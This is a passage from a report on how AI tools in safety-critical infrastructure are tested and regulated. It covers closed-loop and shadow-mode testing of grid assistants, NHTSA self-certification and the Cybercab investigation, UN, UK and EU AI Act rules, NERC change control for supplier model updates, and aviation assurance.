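A supplier's update can change a tool's behaviour without warning, and the change could be large. In Grid-Mind, an agent that ran most studies with another language model ran none with GPT-4o. Mylonas and colleagues avoided surprise updates by running the models on their own computers.

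### Testing for rare cascading failures

A test grid is useful for finding errors, but it covers very few of the ways a cascade can develop. The 118-bus grid has 186 lines and transformers and 54 generators, so an N-1 study has to simulate 240 failures. There are 28,680 possible pairs of failures and about 2.3 million combinations of three. The order and timing of the failures and the level of demand also matter. A real grid can have thousands of components, and its cascades may involve protective equipment with the wrong settings, lost communications and operators working from outdated information, none of which a power-flow calculation normally includes.

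Replaying historical data tests a tool under realistic demand and weather, but the records contain few cascades. Suppose a control room comes close to a cascade once a year. To show with 95% confidence that a tool gives bad advice in fewer than one in ten such events, evaluators would need about 30 events with no bad advice, or 30 years of records. The earlier calculation of control-room hours faced the same obstacle, which arises here even for a very modest target.

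A replay also shares a weakness with open-loop driving tests. If the tool proposes opening a different line from the one the operators opened, the recording cannot show whether that would have prevented the blackout or spread it.

In a closed-loop trial, engineers could start with a heavily loaded simulated grid, disconnect a line, give the assistant outdated data and have an operator respond. They could compare teams with and without the assistant by how long they take to restore N-1 security and how many customers they have to cut off. Such trials can create hundreds of emergencies that a control room would rarely experience, though the results depend on how well the simulator represents the seconds after a fault. They provide much stronger evidence that a failure can happen than of how often it would happen in real emergencies.

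The National Academies' *Foundation Models for Scientific Discovery and Innovation* (2025) recommends a sequence of tests for uses such as grid operations. The model first runs with a detailed simulator, then with the actual control equipment, and finally in shadow mode. Engineers set the pass criteria in advance. The model must qualify again after any change to the model itself, its data, the controller or the operating conditions. If the evidence supports a model only in some conditions, the operator should restrict it to those conditions or to an advisory role.

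The requirement to requalify after a change needs a precise definition of "change" for a grid, because operators switch equipment in and out every day. A practical safety case would specify in advance the range of networks and loads that the tests cover. A planned outage within that range would need no new test, but a new line might need one, given how much added lines reduced the accuracy of the grid models.

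Running the tool alongside operators would expose faults that do not appear on a clean test grid, such as late measurements, wrong switch positions and equipment named differently across databases. If the tool made one recommendation an hour, a year would provide 8,760 comparisons with the operators' actions. Agreement would not prove the tool right, since both could rely on the same faulty data. Engineers would need to investigate the disagreements and check a random sample of the agreements. If the year passed without a serious disturbance, the results would support using the tool only in ordinary conditions. Evidence for emergencies would still have to come from closed-loop trials.

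## What regulators ask for as evidence

Running an AI tool alongside staff for a year gives a grid operator useful evidence about the tool, but the law determines whether any outside body will ask for that evidence. In the United States, car makers certify their own vehicles and answer the regulator's questions later, whereas UN and UK rules for automated driving require approval first. The EU's AI Act classes some uses as high-risk and requires documents for them. North American grid standards cover the grid and its computers but don't mention foundation models.

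### Self-certification and the Cybercab

NHTSA sets performance standards, and manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet them. The agency does not approve a vehicle before sale, but it investigates if a certified vehicle appears not to comply.

On 3 September 2026 Tesla began commercial service in Austin with a small number of Cybercabs, robotaxis with no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. NHTSA opened an investigation the same day. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the investigation covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles and examines the process and technical data behind Tesla's certification.

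One issue is whether Tesla decided that some standards do not apply to a car without human controls, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026). For example, if a standard describes how a brake pedal must work, Tesla could argue that it is irrelevant to a car with no pedal, while NHTSA could read it as requiring a pedal. Zoox, another robotaxi company, petitioned NHTSA instead and won approval in July, according to Stan's *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating* (2026).

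NHTSA sent Tesla 21 questions. Rivers (2026) reports in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* that the public version of Tesla's reply contains no information. The agency may have received a full answer, but outsiders cannot judge it.

Even a full answer on whether a car meets federal safety standards might reveal little about its driving model, because the standards mostly cover equipment. The federal regulator, NHTSA, is working on eight rule changes, including ones for brake pedals, windscreen wipers, lighting and mirrors. A car could meet all of those standards and still drive past a stopped school bus. NHTSA gets evidence about how the car drives mainly after launch, through crash reports, investigations and recalls such as Waymo's.

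This system depends on prompt reporting. In 2025 NHTSA opened a separate inquiry because Tesla had submitted many crash reports several months or more after the crashes. Most were due within one or five days of Tesla learning of the crash (NHTSA, 2025). Tesla blamed a data collection problem, which it said it had fixed. If a fleet has ten crashes and four of the reports are months late, then until those reports arrive, its crash rate looks 40% lower than it is. In June 2026 Senator Markey's office (2026) published a letter to NHTSA arguing that Tesla's safety claims for its driver-assistance software had exposed "dangerous gaps" in the agency's data.

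NHTSA may eventually ask for more evidence. A paper it submitted to a UN working group in October lists possible chapters on safety cases, remote assistance, emergency responders and work zones, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulation. Robotaxis have already had trouble with the last three, but the list does not oblige any company to produce evidence.

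### Approval before use

On 24 June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle regulation adopted rules for fully driverless vehicles, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. One version, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries whose authorities approve a type of vehicle before sale. The other, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, also suits countries that rely on self-certification, including the United States. Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026) explains that each country has to implement the global regulation through its own rule-making, so its adoption did not change what Tesla had to prove in Austin.

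According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a manufacturer needs:

- a safety management system, meaning the company's procedures for finding and controlling hazards
- tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads
- a safety case that the system can perform the entire driving task
- monitoring and reporting after deployment

UN News (2026) reports that auditors must examine the safety management system and that simulators must meet strict credibility criteria. So a company with billions of simulated miles would still have to show how well its simulator predicts real driving.

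The rules set no maximum crash rate. GlobalAutoRegs reports that they rely more on the safety case and on monitoring in service than on pass/fail tests. This suits a learned system, because a developer could train a model to pass a fixed list of manoeuvres without making it safer elsewhere. But two authorities could read the same safety case and disagree about whether the evidence is enough.

Countries that use Regulation 185 generally accept each other's approvals. Switzerland asked whether the requirements for an authority's expertise also apply to authorities that receive an approval from abroad, and the UK's representative answered that they apply only to the authority that grants it. One authority's mistake could therefore put the same faulty system on the roads of many countries. China is writing its own regulation, based on the global draft but with more detailed provisions.

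The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles under which authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is a higher standard than matching the average driver, but it is harder to measure because there are no mileage figures for careful drivers alone. Assessors will therefore have to rely partly on judgments about behaviour, such as whether a careful driver would have slowed down beside double-parked cars near a school.

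The Act makes a company responsible for how an authorised vehicle drives and creates offences for withholding safety information or giving false information. It leaves much of the detail to later regulations. In 2025 the government said it planned to issue permits for pilot taxi and bus services from spring 2026 and bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

### The EU AI Act and critical infrastructure

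The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026. In July the EU postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Under the new dates in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, none of these duties yet applies to a traffic or grid system as of December 2026.

| Where the AI is used | When the high-risk duties begin |
|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure, including road traffic and electricity supply | 2 December 2027 |
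| Products such as cable cars, where the AI is a safety component and the product needs outside assessment | 2 August 2028 |
| Cars, trains and aircraft | No single date, because each sector's own rules have to incorporate the requirements |

A system already in use before the regulation's duties take effect is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. This gives a private grid company a reason to install a tool early and avoid changing it. Even an update that repairs a fault could require all the paperwork at once if it counts as a significant change. The regulation does not specify whether replacing one language model with another would count.

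In road traffic and electricity supply, AI counts as high-risk only if it is a safety component. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) adds that the operator must be one that its government has formally identified as critical. The draft gives these examples:

| AI system | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Monitors traffic and adjusts the traffic lights | Yes |
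| Translates between a transport control centre and drivers in real time | Yes |
| Analyses traffic flow but does not directly trigger changes | No |
| Detects anomalies to support decisions about grid stability or shutdowns | Yes |
| Forecasts electricity demand | No |
| Looks only for cyberattacks on the grid | No |

A system like Beijing's would probably be high-risk because it controls traffic lights. A tool can also qualify without direct control, so the anomaly detector could be high-risk even though it only advises operators, and so could the translator, which only relays what people say.

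A control-room chatbot is harder to classify. The July amendments exclude AI used solely for user assistance, efficiency or convenience, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A chatbot that looks up yesterday's demand seems to be excluded, but one that advises which line to open probably isn't. The Commission published its draft in May, before this wording became law, and the examples could change.

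Under the draft, assessors should also consider whether a backup could prevent the harm. That is reasonable, but it makes the system's legal classification depend on an engineering claim that may be wrong. If a backup uses the same faulty network data as the AI, it may fail at the same time. A provider that overlooked this could conclude that its system is not high-risk, and would then not have to produce the evidence that would expose the mistake.

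### What a provider has to document

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must hold technical documentation that lets authorities assess whether the system complies. The documentation must describe the system's purpose and design, its data, test results, risk management and human oversight, and any pre-trained model from another company, including how the provider integrated or modified it. The provider must also have a plan for monitoring the system after release, and must report serious incidents.

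These documents contain much of what a safety case needs, but the Act does not require the provider to connect them in one argument. A file could contain a good accuracy test and a good list of hazards without showing that the test covers those hazards. The provider must also state the system's accuracy, but the Act sets no minimum.

Providers of infrastructure systems generally assess their own compliance. Among the uses the Act lists as high-risk, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessment bodies. The European process for a traffic-light controller therefore resembles American self-certification, except that European law specifies what the provider's file must contain.

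Most of the European Union's *EU AI Act* (2024) does not apply directly to a driving model in a car that needs type approval. Instead, Article 109 requires future vehicle rules on AI safety components to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account. The July amendments also let member states permit real-world tests of such systems, under a framework that they must first send to the Commission.

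### What a deployer can obtain from the model's supplier

The AI Act already requires suppliers of general-purpose models to document the models' capabilities and limitations for companies that build on them. This information is general, so a city could not learn from it how often a model misreads a queue at the city's junctions.

A stronger duty takes effect with the other high-risk rules. The provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of the model inside it must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. If a company turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must disclose known limitations and failure modes and give access for testing. The July amendments added fines for breaking these duties.

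The original provider owes no such cooperation if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The duties also don't apply directly to vehicles under type approval, so a company that builds a traffic-light controller on a language model could have a stronger legal claim to information than a car maker using the same model.

No law forces a supplier to accept a customer, so a lot still depends on the contract. The supplier could agree to keep the tested version available, announce changes in advance, and record which version produced each answer.

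### Grid standards and unseen model changes

NERC, which sets mandatory reliability standards for the North American grid, regulates the grid's condition more than the tools operators use. Transmission operators must assess the state of their network at least once every 30 minutes. They also need a process for dealing with poor-quality analysis in those assessments, which is about as close as the standards come to a requirement for AI models. No standard limits how often a language model may be wrong, but if it gives bad advice and a line overloads, the operator is responsible for the overload.

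NERC's CIP-010 security standard also requires utilities to record the approved configuration of important computer systems, including installed software and security patches. Utilities must authorise and document changes to this baseline.

*AI Change Management for Utilities*, by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, points out that a supplier's model update can change a tool's behaviour without changing the baseline. If a utility's chatbot runs on the supplier's servers, the supplier can replace the model without altering any program on the utility's own computers, so the update may never enter the change process. Staff can cause a similar problem by connecting an approved tool to a new source of data. Some AI tools fall outside these security standards but could still affect operations.

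Ampyx Cyber recommends asking which changes to models, prompts, data sources and permissions can alter the tool's behaviour, and whether the utility tests them against a known baseline. A utility could also check for unannounced changes by sending the tool the same 300 test requests every night. If an update altered the answers to one request in 50, the test would have a 99.8% chance of catching at least one altered answer, provided the requests were representative. The utility would first have to measure how much the answers vary when nothing has changed. If the test detected a change, engineers would still have to find out whether it had made the tool worse.

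### Aviation

Aviation authorities set a numerical target, usually interpreted as less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Since testing alone cannot show that a system meets this target, they accept evidence of disciplined development instead. For the most critical software, developers trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. They cannot do this for a foundation model because no particular set of its parameters implements a requirement such as "detect another aircraft".

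The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in service. Engineers can test a fixed version before release, but a system that keeps learning needs assurance throughout its use. A language model that its supplier replaces every few months is fixed between updates, but each replacement needs new evidence.

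EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, published guidance in 2024 on AI that assists people or teams up with them. EASA asks for "learning assurance", which covers the data, the training and the verification of the result, much as AMLAS does. In November 2025 it proposed more formal guidance on trustworthy AI, covering supervised and unsupervised learning. The EU's July 2026 amendments also require a wider range of aviation rules to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account. An airline supplier that builds on a general-purpose model would struggle to provide learning assurance, because it did not choose the training data.

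SMART, the FAA's air traffic tool, differs because it advises people on the ground and is not part of an aircraft. The FAA both runs American air traffic control and regulates aviation safety, so an outside review would be especially valuable.

### How each route would treat a small pilot

| Route | Safety case | Failure-rate target | Incident reports | Notice of model changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
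| US road vehicles | Not required | None for driving | Crashes | No general duty, but recalls must be reported |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Required | No number | Required | Required if the change affects the approved type |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Left to detailed rules | At least as safe as careful, competent drivers, with no number | Required, with details in later rules | Left to detailed rules |
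| EU AI Act, infrastructure | Technical documentation instead | No number | Serious incidents | Substantial changes need a new assessment |
| NERC standards | Not required | Limits for the grid, none for the model | Grid disturbances and cyber incidents | Only internal approval, if the change affects the controlled configuration |
| Aircraft certification | Evidence of compliance, including safety assessments | Yes, for the aircraft's systems | Required | Design changes need approval |

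Suppose a company has completed 300 driverless shuttle trips without a failure. Under American self-certification, it does not have to show the federal regulator this record before it expands, though a state may require a permit. One bad trip could matter more than all 300, because it can lead to an investigation, as happened with Waymo and the school buses.

Under the UN rules, the pilot's 300 trips would count as real-road testing within the safety case. A good assessor would ask whether the software had changed during the pilot, how varied the trips were and whether the company had run other pilots. Even if the answers were satisfactory, the trips would at most support a claim that the failure rate on those streets is below about 1% per trip.

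A traffic-light provider could include a pilot in its AI Act documentation, but no outside body would normally have to assess the pilot before the system's release. Under NERC's standards, a utility could use a pilot to convince its own managers, but it would not have to submit the result to a regulator. An aviation authority could accept a trial as supporting evidence, but not as proof that a system meets the numerical target.

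### Flexible or strict entry

The best argument for flexible entry is that some evidence comes only from operation. A regulator that demanded proof of a low crash rate before allowing any driverless cars would never receive it. Old rules can also block a new design without making anyone safer, as a mirror requirement might for a car with no driver. If driverless cars are safer than human drivers, each year of delay also means more road deaths.

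NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, supports removing such barriers but insists that companies follow the existing standards until the agency changes them. According to Axios, Tesla and the Trump administration share the same goal but may disagree about the pace. The EU gave a similar practical reason for its postponement, saying that companies would otherwise have had to comply before the standards explaining how to do so were ready.

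Strict entry requirements protect people who never agreed to take part in the test. Pedestrians share the road with a new robotaxi from its first day, and a software fault can affect every car in the fleet. A regulator that waits for incidents also depends on companies to report them promptly.

A regulator could let a fleet grow in stages. In Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles. By the rule of 3/n, a fleet would need to drive about 800,000 miles without an injury crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. A hundred cars each driving 100 miles a day would cover that distance in 80 days. If no injury crash occurred, the regulator could then allow a larger fleet.

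But this test would often reject a good system. A fleet as safe as Waymo's would have about a 40% chance of at least one injury crash over that distance, partly because the count includes crashes that other drivers cause. A practical rule would have to require more miles and allow a few crashes, with that number set before the trial began. It would also need separate tests for hazards such as flooded roads and closed lanes, which a hundred cars might not encounter in 80 days.

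The case for flexibility is weaker in a grid control room. An AI adviser can run in shadow mode for a year without affecting the grid, and engineers can test it on simulated emergencies. A regulator could therefore demand both kinds of evidence before operators rely on the tool, and collecting it would add no risk to the public.
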